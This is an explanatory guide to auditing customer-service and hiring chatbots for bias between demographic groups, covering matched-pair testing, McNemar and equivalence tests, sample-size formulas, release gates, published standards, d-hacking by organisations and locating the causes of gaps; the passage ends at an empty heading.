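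None of the hiring studies in this section can show how well the applicants would have done the job. Gao and colleagues used fictitious applicants, who never start work. Gaebler and colleagues had no data on how the teachers performed and relied on an informal look to judge the ratings plausible. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they could not say whether the people pymetrics rejected would have performed well.

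With performance data, an auditor can fit this equation:

performance = a + b × score + c × group + d × score × group

Here "group" is 1 for women and 0 for men. If c and d are both zero, men and women with the same score perform equally well on average. If c is positive and d is zero, women do better on average than men with the same score, so the chatbot underrates women. Suppose women who score 65 work as well as men who score 70. With a cut-off of 70, the employer would reject women who are as good as some of the men it interviews.

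Comparing the correlation between scores and performance within each group is not enough, because it could be identical for men and women even if the chatbot took 5 points off every woman's score.

A new chatbot has no hires to study, but the employer can ask its current warehouse staff to take the interview, then compare their scores with records such as loading errors. Supervisors' ratings are easier to obtain but may contain the same bias the audit is meant to detect. The staff have also passed one selection process, so they probably differ less from one another than applicants do, which makes any link between scores and performance look weaker. If only a dozen of the forklift drivers are women, the estimates of c and d will be too uncertain to use.

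In that case the employer should record the answer as unknown and keep collecting data after launch. The employer cannot tell from data on hires alone whether the cut-off is too high, because there is no record of how rejected applicants would have performed. To find out, the employer could also interview a random sample of applicants who score just below the cut-off, hire those who do well, and compare their later work with that of hires who scored just above it.

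## How many tests are enough, and when is a difference real?

About 1,200 to 1,300 matched pairs, each built on a different case, are enough to detect or rule out a 2-percentage-point gap in refund or interview rates. This assumes that the two versions in a pair receive different decisions about 6% of the time. An auditor needs more pairs if the chatbot is erratic, many pairs reuse the same few cases, or the audit compares many groups.

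### Three sources of variation

Suppose a chatbot grants Emily a refund 2 percentage points more often than Lakisha in one test. A second auditor could get a different figure because the chatbot's answers to the same message vary between runs, the auditor words the complaint differently, or the auditor picks other scenarios, such as a toaster that never arrived. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, takes these three sources of variation from Biderman and colleagues, who stress that researchers should report all of them.

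If the auditor writes W wordings for each of n scenarios and runs each wording K times, the uncertainty in the average gap is:

variance = (scenario variance + wording variance ÷ W + run variance ÷ WK) ÷ n

Adding scenarios shrinks the whole sum, but adding runs shrinks only the last term in the brackets. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example comparing two models on 198 questions. Running each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

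How much it helps to repeat a test depends on the task. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. For a creative task, inventing uses for plastic bottles, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 11% to 34% of the variance to differences between runs of the same prompt. A pilot with two or three runs of each message will show how much a particular chatbot's responses vary between runs.

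Setting the temperature to zero does not solve the problem. Repeating each question averages out variation between runs, but Miller shows that a temperature of zero can turn that variation into variation between questions, which repetition does not average out.

Using a model as the grader adds another source of variation. In a test of safety ratings, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) traced 44% of the variance in the average rating to the choice of grader and less than 0.5% to the wording of the prompt. Comparing matched pairs removes part of the grader's effect, because a grader that is equally harsh to everyone lowers both scores by the same amount.

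To see whether wording changes a gap between groups, the auditor has to try each wording on the same scenarios. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), rewording an instruction at first seemed to shift scores against Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the Black names in that part of the test happened to be paired with weaker applications. With the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points.

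### Ten scenarios, 10,000 runs

Suppose the retailer writes ten refund scenarios and runs each as a matched pair 1,000 times. In nine scenarios, the two customers get refunds equally often. In the tenth, where the customer has lost the order number, Emily gets her refund 20 percentage points more often, so the average gap across all ten is 2 points. If the auditor treats the 10,000 pairs as independent and the two customers get different outcomes in 6% of them, the 95% confidence interval (the range of gaps compatible with the data) runs from about 1.5 to 2.5 points.

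That interval describes only these ten scenarios. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates a system's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions, and calculates the uncertainty differently for each. The retailer wants to know about refunds in general, and for that it has only ten observations, one of which shows a gap. Another ten scenarios might include three lost order numbers or none.

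Resampling by scenario takes this into account. Software draws ten scenarios at random from the original ten, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all 1,000 pairs from each scenario it draws, calculates the average gap, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. In the retailer's case, about 35% of the sets of ten leave out the tenth scenario and show almost no gap, and the interval runs from about 0 to 6 points. The auditor should conclude that the chatbot has a problem with lost order numbers and that the size of the overall gap is still unknown.

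A formula gives the same correction in advance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of pairs per scenario, and ρ measures how similar the gaps are within a scenario, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the total number of pairs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent pairs. In the example ρ is only about 0.06, but with 1,000 pairs per scenario the design effect is 61, so the 10,000 pairs provide about as much information as 160 independent pairs.

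Real tests show smaller but still serious effects. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, was three times the naive one, which treats every question as independent. Paraphrases of the same question also need to be grouped, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.

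Resampling becomes unreliable when there are few scenarios and the outcome is rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 test items. An ordinary formula gave one effect a p-value of 0.025, but resampling gave 0.18 because the rare outcome had almost vanished from some of the resampled sets. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) Writing more scenarios fixes this problem.

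### McNemar's test

For yes-or-no decisions, the standard test for matched pairs is McNemar's. It uses only the discordant pairs, on the reasoning that if the name makes no difference, each of them is equally likely to favour either applicant:

statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only Greg advances, and c is the number in which only Jamal does. For GPT-3.5-turbo in the résumé test by Gao and colleagues, b was 953 and c was 443, so the statistic is (953 − 443)² ÷ (953 + 443), or about 186. If names made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 rules out chance for practical purposes.

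The statistic does not measure the size of the gap, which is 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 points. The same discordant pairs among 2.4 million pairs would give the same statistic, 186, but a gap of only 0.02 points. An audit should therefore report the gap and its interval alongside the test result.

Gao and colleagues used each of 6,006 job postings for four pairs, so they resampled by posting and got an interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points. Treating all the pairs as independent gives the same interval to two decimal places, because each posting had only four pairs and the gap evidently did not depend much on the posting. An auditor would need to check whether this also holds in their own data.

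When few pairs are discordant, a difference can be significant under one version of the test but not another. Suppose 11 pairs are discordant, nine in Emily's favour and two in Lakisha's.

| Version of McNemar's test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.035 |
| With continuity correction | 0.070 |
| Exact | 0.065 |
| Mid-p | 0.039 |

Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, prefer the exact version of the McNemar test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, make a better case for the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. They calculated error rates for 9,595 situations with up to 100 pairs. The mid-p version never raised false alarms more than 5% of the time, while the exact and continuity-corrected versions were so strict that they missed many real differences.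 In a bias audit, missing a real difference can let a chatbot pass even though it treats some users worse than others.

### How many pairs?

The sample size follows from the same counts. Each pair scores +1 if only Greg advances, −1 if only Jamal does, and 0 if both get the same decision. The average score is the gap, g. If p is the share of discordant pairs, the variance of a single score is p − g², which equals p when there is no gap.

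With n pairs, an observed gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96√(p/n). For the test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, that gap must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above this threshold:

g = 1.96√(p/n) + 0.84√((p − g²)/n)

Solving for n gives:

n = [1.96√p + 0.84√(p − g²)]² ÷ g²

Medical researchers use this formula to compare two tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. With 6% discordant pairs and a gap of 2 points, it gives about 1,175 pairs. Düvel and Kopiez describe another formula, which gives 1,138, and advise taking the higher figure when methods differ.

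Detecting a gap of 1 point instead of 2 requires about 4,700 pairs if 6% of pairs are discordant. If the gap stays at 2 points but the share of discordant pairs doubles to 12%, the test requires about 2,350 pairs, so an erratic chatbot needs more test pairs even if it is unbiased.

The retailer's plan has 250 pairs for disputed refunds. If 12% of them are discordant, a test of that size can reliably detect a gap of about 6 points. That is enough to find the 8-point gap in the earlier example, but the test would probably miss a 3-point gap.

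### Why "no significant difference" does not show equal treatment

Suppose an employer runs only 100 pairs and six are discordant, four in Greg's favour and two in Jamal's. McNemar's statistic is 0.67, far from significant. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 7 percentage points, so the chatbot could still be advancing applicants like Greg 7 points more often. Smaller tests are more likely to miss a bias of this size.

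Published audits can also be too small to rule out a bias they didn't detect. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant differences, then checked whether their data could rule out a racial penalty as large as the 0.067 ranking places reported in an earlier study. For hiring, they could rule out any penalty above 0.052 places after adding 12,000 candidate slots. For loans and emergency care, they could rule out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively, so a penalty of 0.067 places could still exist in both.

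An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the equivalence margin, the largest difference the organisation has agreed in advance to treat as negligible. The chatbot passes only if the data give enough evidence to reject that assumption. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap above the margin and one to rule out an equally large gap in the other direction. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin in both directions. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends this as the standard for compliance audits, partly because a larger sample makes it easier for a fair system to pass. With an ordinary test, a larger sample makes a trivial gap more likely to count against the system.

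If there is no true gap, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing is:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × p ÷ margin²

The 1.645 comes from running each one-sided test at the 5% level. The 1.28 replaces the earlier 0.84 because chance can push the result towards either edge of the margin, which leaves a 10% risk on each side. With 6% discordant pairs and a margin of 2 points, the audit needs about 1,285 pairs.

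Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, keeps 0.84 and gets 928 pairs for the same inputs. That is too few, because an unbiased chatbot would pass only about 60% of the time. Singh's main argument still holds. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none came with a margin stated in advance.

The figure of 1,285 pairs is also a minimum. If the true gap is 1 point, still within the 2-point margin, the test needs about 3,700 pairs. With a 1-point margin, it needs about 5,140 even if there is no gap. The choice of margin can also change the result. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested whether nine biases of GPT-4.1 had changed over a year. Five passed as unchanged with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, but none did with a margin of 0.10, where the test was too small to give a useful answer for some biases.

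Reusing scenarios increases all these numbers. The table assumes 6% discordant pairs, a gap or margin of 2 points, and a ρ of 0.1.

| Pairs per scenario | Design effect | Pairs to detect the gap | Pairs to show equivalence | Scenarios to show equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,175 | 1,285 | 1,285 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1,645 | 1,799 | 360 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 6,933 | 7,582 | 152 |

Five pairs per scenario is often a sensible compromise, because people have to write and check each scenario, while extra runs cost little. For the programming problems, Zhou, Wen and colleagues calculated that five runs per problem would make the best use of a budget if a new problem cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as a run.

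### Clear but trivial, or serious but uncertain

The two kinds of test check different things, so their results can combine in four ways. Here the margin is 2 points, and a positive gap favours Greg. The results for 1,285 pairs are invented, while the last row uses Gao and colleagues' counts for Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Pairs | Only Greg advances | Only Jamal advances | Gap in points (90% interval) | Significant? | Equivalent? |
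|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,285 | 42 | 35 | 0.5 (−0.6 to 1.7) | No | Yes |
| 1,285 | 45 | 32 | 1.0 (−0.1 to 2.1) | No | Not shown |
| 1,285 | 52 | 25 | 2.1 (1.0 to 3.2) | Yes | Not shown |
| 24,024 | 404 | 571 | −0.7 (−0.9 to −0.5) | Yes | Yes |

The second row is inconclusive, and the auditor should report it that way and run more pairs. In the last row, the preference for Black names is real but well inside the margin (the next section covers who should set it). Whether the preference is trivial depends partly on scale, since 0.7 points among 10,000 White applicants is 70 lost interviews. A small average gap is also no defence against an applicant who can prove that the chatbot rejected him because of his race.

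Conversely, a difference can be serious but not statistically significant. Suppose the refund chatbot falsely accuses Lakisha of fraud in four of 60 pairs and never accuses Emily. The mid-p value is 0.06, which is not significant. The retailer should still read those four conversations and test more fraud scenarios before launch, because the harm is severe and extra pairs cost little to run.

### Many groups and measures

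An audit that compares five pairs of groups on eight measures makes 40 comparisons. If the chatbot is unbiased, the comparisons are independent, and each is tested at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 40 needs a p-value below 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias, and the correction removed two of their findings, the small preferences for Black names in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. But the correction also hides real gaps.

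The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, usually to 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m with 0.05 × k ÷ m. The largest p-value below its threshold, and every smaller one, counts as significant. With ten comparisons, the first five thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. If the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.2, four results count as significant, compared with two under Bonferroni.

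Benjamini-Hochberg suits most bias audits better, because a missed gap harms customers or applicants, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation. The auditor can retest flagged gaps on new scenarios. Either correction must count every comparison the auditor ran. *evalci* (2026) describes a software package that enforces this by correcting across all pairwise comparisons instead of a subset the user picks. A vendor could also abuse the correction by adding dozens of irrelevant measures, which would make gaps on the relevant ones harder to detect.

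The more groups that must pass an equivalence test, the more likely an unbiased chatbot is to fail at least one. If each of ten groups has an 80% chance of passing, and the results are independent, an unbiased chatbot will pass all ten only about 11% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the auditor needs about 2,300 pairs per group instead of 1,285.

### Small intersectional groups

Four racial groups, two sexes, two age bands and a stated disability or none make 32 combinations. Comparing 31 of them with the remaining one would take about 40,000 pairs, at 1,285 per comparison. A script can collect that many first replies, but there may be too few names to support the conclusion. Vohra and Ravikiran used five pairs of first and last names for each combination of race and sex, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can say about individual names. If 1,000 pairs share five names and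 ρ within a name is 0.02, the design effect is about 5, so the pairs give only as much information as about 200 independent ones. Resampling by name as well as by scenario will show this loss of precision.

The auditor should choose a few combinations in advance, such as older women applying for forklift jobs, and use enough names and scenarios to test each one properly. For the rest, the report can give the gap and its interval without a verdict. Alternatively, the auditor can estimate all the groups together with a mixed model, a statistical method that NIST recommends for AI tests. It usually pulls the noisy estimates for small groups towards the average. This prevents false alarms but can hide a real gap in one small group, so the report should also include the raw figures.

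It is harder to get more recordings and human testers. If only three of the retailer's 40 speakers of Indian English are over 65, no formula will produce a reliable figure for older speakers. The auditor should describe what happened to those three and recruit more.

### What to fix in writing beforehand

An auditor who chooses the analysis after seeing the results can usually find one that looks good. Yashwant and colleagues call one form of this "threshold-shopping", in which an organisation adjusts its pass marks until the chatbot passes. To prevent it, the auditor should write and date an analysis plan before the main test. For the screening chatbot, it should state:

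- the main comparison, such as interview decisions for names that raters read as Black or White
- every other group and measure, and the correction that will cover them
- the number of scenarios, wordings, names and runs
- the margin, the power, the expected share of discordant pairs, and the sample size that follows
- the version of McNemar's test, and whether to resample by scenario, by name or both
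- how to count timeouts, crashes and unreadable replies, because dropping them could hide a gap
- when testing will stop

Without the stopping rule, an auditor could check the results five times during the test and stop at the first significant one, which would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. Stopping as soon as an equivalence test passes similarly makes a false pass more likely.

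The plan should also include a check that the test can detect a disparity deliberately added to the data. Vohra and Ravikiran altered some of their ranking data to create disparities of known size. Their analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero.

The auditor can still explore the data afterwards, as long as the report labels those analyses as unplanned. Vohra and Ravikiran added five extensions after their main analysis and kept them separate from the 36 planned comparisons. The auditor can also add pairs without biasing the result if whoever decides to add them sees only the total number of discordant pairs and not which name did better. For example, if 9% of pairs turn out to be discordant instead of 6%, an equivalence test needs about 1,930 pairs in total.

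## How do audit results decide whether the chatbot is released?

A release gate is a point at which a chatbot may not go live unless it meets conditions that the organisation wrote down beforehand. In a bias audit, the main conditions are the equivalence margins. Comparing each measured gap and its confidence interval with the margin leads to one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | When it applies |
|---|---|
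| Release | The whole 90% interval lies inside the margin for every main comparison, and no severe failure remains |
| Limited release | The chatbot meets the conditions for some tasks, and the organisation can keep it away from the others |
| More testing | The interval includes gaps on both sides of the margin |
| Block | The whole interval lies beyond the margin, or the chatbot does severe harm that nobody has fixed |

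The manager responsible for the service, such as the retailer's head of customer operations, proposes the margins before testing starts, with stricter ones for worse harms. The auditors test a frozen version of the chatbot and report every gap with its interval. A named person outside the product team then decides whether to release it and records the reasons, along with any objections. This person's bonus should not depend on the launch date.

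### What the standards leave open

Published standards describe much of this procedure, but they leave the size of the margin to the organisation.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (2022) requires the company's product teams to document a target for the maximum difference between groups on each fairness measure. A refund chatbot would fall under the standard's goal for quality of service. A screening chatbot would also fall under its goal for systems that allocate opportunities in areas such as employment and finance. The standard doesn't specify a maximum difference for either goal.

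Missing the target does not automatically stop a release, but the team must reconsider the design, document any "justifiable factors" behind the remaining gap, such as background noise in speech recognition, and publish information about the gap for customers. An organisation that copies this rule should decide beforehand which factors count. Otherwise, a team could list dialect as a justifiable factor and excuse the failure the audit was meant to find.

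NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation. It makes executives responsible for decisions about risk and calls for assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not front-line developers. It also calls for someone to decide whether deployment should proceed. However, the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and it leaves threshold values to human judgement. The closest it comes to blocking a release is advising organisations to stop deployment if severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent.

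NIST is revising this framework, which the White House told NIST in July 2025 to strip of references to diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for comment, the *SI Risk Management Framework 2.0* ("SI" means "super intelligence"). Another draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. NIST therefore seems unlikely to set a universal fairness threshold.

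ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and to have designated managers approve the risks that remain. IEEE 7003, a standard on algorithmic bias, has organisations keep a "bias profile", a record of affected groups, risks and evaluations over a system's life. Neither standard specifies how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Independent bodies certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers how a company manages AI, so a certified company could still release a badly biased chatbot.

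### How to justify a margin

A good first step is to convert the margin into a number of people. Suppose 50,000 customers with names that people read as Black ask the retailer each year for refunds they are due. With a 2-point gap, about 1,000 of them would miss out on a refund, and with a half-point gap, about 250 would. The retailer should choose a number it could defend to those customers. Microsoft's standard recommends working with members of the affected groups to understand the harm, and the retailer could show them these numbers.

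A margin that seems strict for refunds can be loose for hiring. With a 2-point margin, a screening chatbot could pass with nearly as much racial bias as Kline and colleagues found among large employers. A 1-point margin is easier to defend but requires about four times as many test pairs.

The right margin also depends on the selection rate. A 1-point gap means a group gets 2% fewer interviews if the chatbot advances half of all applicants, but 25% fewer if it advances only 4%. An employer that rejects nearly everyone should therefore set the margin as a percentage of the selection rate.

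Neither the test budget nor the record of human staff justifies a margin. With 300 pairs, of which 6% are discordant, an unbiased chatbot needs a margin of about 4 points to have a good chance of passing. That is a reason to run more pairs, not to accept a 4-point gap. If staff wrongly refuse customers named Lakisha 3 points more often than customers named Emily, a chatbot that does the same continues the discrimination. Comparing the chatbot with staff is still useful, because staff will serve the customers if the chatbot is blocked.

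Margins also need a minimum standard of service beside them, since a chatbot that wrongly refuses 30% of customers in every group has a gap of zero. The two example organisations might set these limits:

| Outcome | Largest gap between groups | Limit for every group |
|---|---|---|
| False accusation of fraud | No repeatable gap | Below 0.5% of conversations |
| Refund that is due | 2 points | At least 90% paid |
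| Needless question | 5 points | At most 10% of conversations |
| Interview decision on identical answers | 1 point | None, since it depends on the number of vacancies |

If a chatbot makes no false accusations in 600 independent conversations with innocent customers from one group, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true rate for that group is below 0.5%, though no test can prove that it is zero.

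The chatbot can have a serious fault even when the average is within the margin, as with the earlier problem with lost order numbers. The gate should therefore require the retailer to fix any large gap that reappears when the auditor repeats a scenario.

### Why the four-fifths ratio suits refunds badly

A retailer that borrows the familiar four-fifths rule could release a chatbot that wrongly refuses far more refunds to one group than to another. If the chatbot pays 95% of the refunds due to customers with names like Emily, the rule would allow it to pay only 76% of those due to customers with names like Lakisha. Of every 100 customers owed refunds in each group, 19 more would lose money in the second group, and the refusal rate would be nearly five times as high (24% versus 5%). The rule has the same problem when a screening chatbot advances nearly everyone.

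The rule was also designed to compare different applicants, whose qualifications may differ for legitimate reasons, whereas the two customers in a matched pair have the same kettle and the same claim. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) points out that courts treat the ratio as a rule of thumb even in employment cases.

### Two decisions

Suppose the retailer raised the number of routine refund pairs from 450 to 1,300 because 450 were too few for a 2-point margin. Each pair uses a different case. A positive gap means the chatbot favoured Emily.

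| Scenario | Pairs | Solved only for Emily | Solved only for Lakisha | Gap in points (90% interval) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking an order | 300 | 3 | 3 | 0.0 (−1.3 to 1.3) | 5 |
| Routine refund | 1,300 | 41 | 37 | 0.3 (−0.8 to 1.4) | 2 |
| Disputed refund | 250 | 25 | 5 | 8.0 (4.5 to 11.5) | 2 |

Order tracking and routine refunds pass. Disputed refunds clearly fail because even the lower end of the interval is more than twice the margin. If the release decision had used only the traffic-weighted gap of 0.9 points, the whole chatbot would probably have been released.

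If the chatbot also passes the other measures, the retailer should give it a limited release, with the chatbot tracking orders and paying routine refunds while staff handle every dispute. The retailer must first check that the chatbot recognises disputes equally well for both groups, because Lakisha won't reach the staff if it treats her complaint as a routine request.

If release is limited because the chatbot failed a task in the audit, the limit should apply to that task. Releasing the full chatbot to 5% of customers would expose fewer people to the fault, but the chatbot would still treat each of them just as badly. Sending only customers with names like Lakisha to staff would create a new inequality if staff take longer to reply than the chatbot.

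For the screening chatbot, suppose the employer runs 5,200 pairs with a margin of 1 percentage point. Greg alone advances in 172 pairs and Jamal alone in 140, a gap of 0.6 points with a 90% interval from 0.1 to 1.2. The interval extends past the margin, so the true gap could still be larger than 1 point and the decision is to test further. The product team might argue for release because the estimate is inside the margin and McNemar's test finds no significant difference, but neither result rules out a gap larger than 1 point.

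If the true gap is 0.6 points, the employer would need about 23,000 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within the margin. Reading the 312 discordant pairs first would take less work and might reveal a cause that the team can fix.

The gate must also include the results for unmatched test applicants. Suppose this chatbot deducts points for gaps between jobs, which gave women an impact ratio of 0.73 in the earlier example. The employer should then block the release until it removes the rule or can show that the job requires it.

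### Exceptions

Suppose the employer has removed that rule, but its busiest hiring season starts in three weeks and the result for names is still inconclusive. The product team asks for an exception. Someone outside the product team and more senior than the usual decision-maker should consider the request. Nobody should be able to grant an exception for a severe harm or for a gap clearly beyond the margin.

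An exception could allow the chatbot to interview applicants while recruiters make every decision. The evidence favours leaving those decisions to people, since Zhao and Wei found that none of the 40 works they coded established that a system can safely make final hiring decisions alone. But recruiters may simply follow the chatbot, so they should judge the answers before seeing its score and without seeing the applicant's name.

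The exception should expire on a set date, perhaps after 30 days, and the chatbot should switch off then unless it has passed the audit. Until then, the auditor should check the results weekly, and the employer should offer a new interview to anyone the auditor finds was treated unfairly by the chatbot. The employer also needs to know how quickly it can withdraw the chatbot. Microsoft's standard requires teams to document how long it would take to return to an earlier version or turn off a feature everywhere.

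Microsoft's procedure is also looser because its standard sets no deadline for fixing a system that misses its release criteria for human oversight. The team agrees on a plan with reviewers for managing the gap "until it can be closed", so a temporary exception can easily become permanent.

### Have audits changed releases?

Few published cases describe a bias test that stopped a release. The best known, which Yashwant and colleagues cite, is an internal Amazon recruiting tool that learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the project, but the public found out about it from a 2018 Reuters investigation rather than an audit report.

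More often, outsiders find the problem after release. Microsoft (2022) reports changing its speech-to-text technology after an academic study found that such systems made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for White speakers. Microsoft concluded that its pre-release tests had not covered enough varieties of speech. It brought in a sociolinguist and widened its data collection.

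Companies have little reason to publicise a product that failed an internal test, so release gates may stop more systems than have been publicly reported. But there is no good public evidence that they do.

### Choosing tests that pass

Discrimination-hacking, or d-hacking, means searching among models or tests, deliberately or not, until one looks fair. Black and colleagues demonstrated it with mortgage data from Boston. They trained four types of model to keep the rates of favourable predictions for men and women similar, using ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20 points between men and women, compared with 9 to 11 for the other models. But on one split its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A company that reported only that split could have made logistic regression look like the fairest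 choice.

Results can also change with the population. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on one Boston county and tested them on a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points. A retailer that tests its refund chatbot only on messages from city customers could similarly miss a larger gap among rural customers.

With a chatbot, d-hacking could happen through the system prompt. Suppose the product team writes 20 versions, each with a true gap of exactly 2 points, and tests each on separate pairs against a 2-point margin. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team could sincerely believe it had found a fair version.

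Searching for a fairer version is still worthwhile. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that employers and lenders should have a duty to search for one, because equally accurate models can affect groups very differently. The team should search with one set of scenarios, and the auditor should test the chosen version on another set the team has never seen. *D-Hacking* also recommends recording every analysis and renewing the hidden tests regularly, since developers can gradually tune a system even to a test they cannot see.

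An organisation can also make a system look fair by changing what it measures. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes adding protected traits to an analysis or removing them, and exploiting the many definitions of fairness. An employer might drop age from the report after older applicants do badly, or report differences in scores instead of interview decisions because the decisions failed the test. To prevent this, the person who decides on release should compare the final report with the dated analysis plan.

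An audit should use one threshold for the release decision and show it to everyone. Yashwant and colleagues instead show each measure against a strict threshold for researchers and a relaxed one for executives and lawyers. They label the relaxed threshold clearly, but executives often make the release decision, so the relaxed threshold may determine the outcome.

### Who audits, and who sees the results

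Internal auditors know the chatbot well and can test every new version cheaply. But they work for the company that wants to launch it, and their managers can ignore their findings. External auditors are more credible to outsiders, but the company may restrict their access, and because it pays them, those who hope for more work have a reason to be lenient.

For the refund chatbot, internal auditors should be enough if they report directly to the decision-maker and not to the product team. A screening chatbot justifies an external audit before its first release, because a rejected applicant loses more than a customer denied a refund, and New York City requires an independent auditor. The employer should agree to a fee that does not depend on the result and let the external auditor choose some scenarios in secret.

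The employer's lawyers may want to keep the audit under attorney-client privilege. Privilege can encourage honest testing, because a bad result is less likely to become evidence in a lawsuit. But the employer generally cannot use a privileged audit in its defence, and outsiders cannot check whether it chose the tests selectively. Publishing the audit allows that check but gives claimants a starting point for a lawsuit.

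A reasonable compromise is to keep legal advice about the results privileged and treat the test plan, results and release decision as ordinary business records. The employer can then publish a summary that lists the version tested, the groups compared, the margins, and every gap with its interval. It should withhold the test scenarios, because a developer who has them can tune the chatbot to pass.

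### The audit file

The audit file lets someone who was not involved reconstruct the decision. It should contain:

- the version and settings of the chatbot, and the uses the audit covered
- the auditors' names, who paid them, and any conflicts of interest
- the groups and identity signals tested, and the reasons for leaving others out
- the margins, with the reasons for them, the date and the person who approved them
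- the analysis plan and every later change to it
- a log of every version and test, including failed and exploratory ones
- the scenarios, transcripts, raw counts and checks on any model grader
- the less harmful alternatives that the organisation tried or rejected
- the release decision, its reasons, any objections and the signature
- any exceptions, with their safeguards and expiry dates
- the risks that remain, and what customers or applicants will be told about them

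Published guidance covers parts of this list. Microsoft's impact assessment template has teams identify the people affected under each fairness goal, and set and explain priorities among demographic groups. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a summary of NIST's advice by the privacy group EPIC, includes documenting how the organisation determined its risk tolerance. NIST's framework also calls for a record of the risks that an organisation will not or cannot measure. For the refund chatbot, that record might include the risk of poor service to older speakers of Indian English, if the retailer could not recruit enough of them for testing.

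The organisation should keep the file for at least as long as the law requires it to keep the underlying records. The product team should not have access to the hidden scenarios, because the auditor may need them again.

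## Which fixes work, and when must the audit be repeated?

No fix works for every chatbot. Instructions not to discriminate, the cheapest option, have failed in realistic tests. Human review is also unreliable, because reviewers often follow a biased system's recommendations. The most dependable repair is to find and remove the component that causes the gap between groups. The organisation then has to test the repaired chatbot on new cases and repeat the audit whenever a change could affect the results.

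### Finding the cause

The auditor reruns the failed cases while changing one component at a time, restoring each before changing the next. In the earlier example, the refund chatbot resolved disputed refunds 8 points more often for Emily than for Lakisha. Suppose the reruns give these gaps:

| Version tested on the same 250 disputes | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| Complete chatbot | 8 |
| Different help articles | 8 |
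| Different language model | 5 |
| Name removed before the model sees the text | 2 |
| Without the instruction "offer a voucher if the claim seems doubtful" | 1 |

Removing either the name or the instruction nearly closes the gap, so the gap probably arises because the model uses the name to judge who seems doubtful, as the instruction requires. Deleting the instruction is the better fix, because if only the name is removed, the model might judge customers by their dialect instead. The drop from 8 to 5 points with another model could easily be chance in a test this small.

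If two identity signals change together, the auditor can separate their effects by testing every combination. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Estimates for the male versions were 1% to 3% higher on average. The male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The researchers then varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained about a third to three fifths of the gap, and the wording explained the rest. An employer that hid only the names, titles and pronouns would therefore have left much of the gap in place.

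### Instructions not to discriminate

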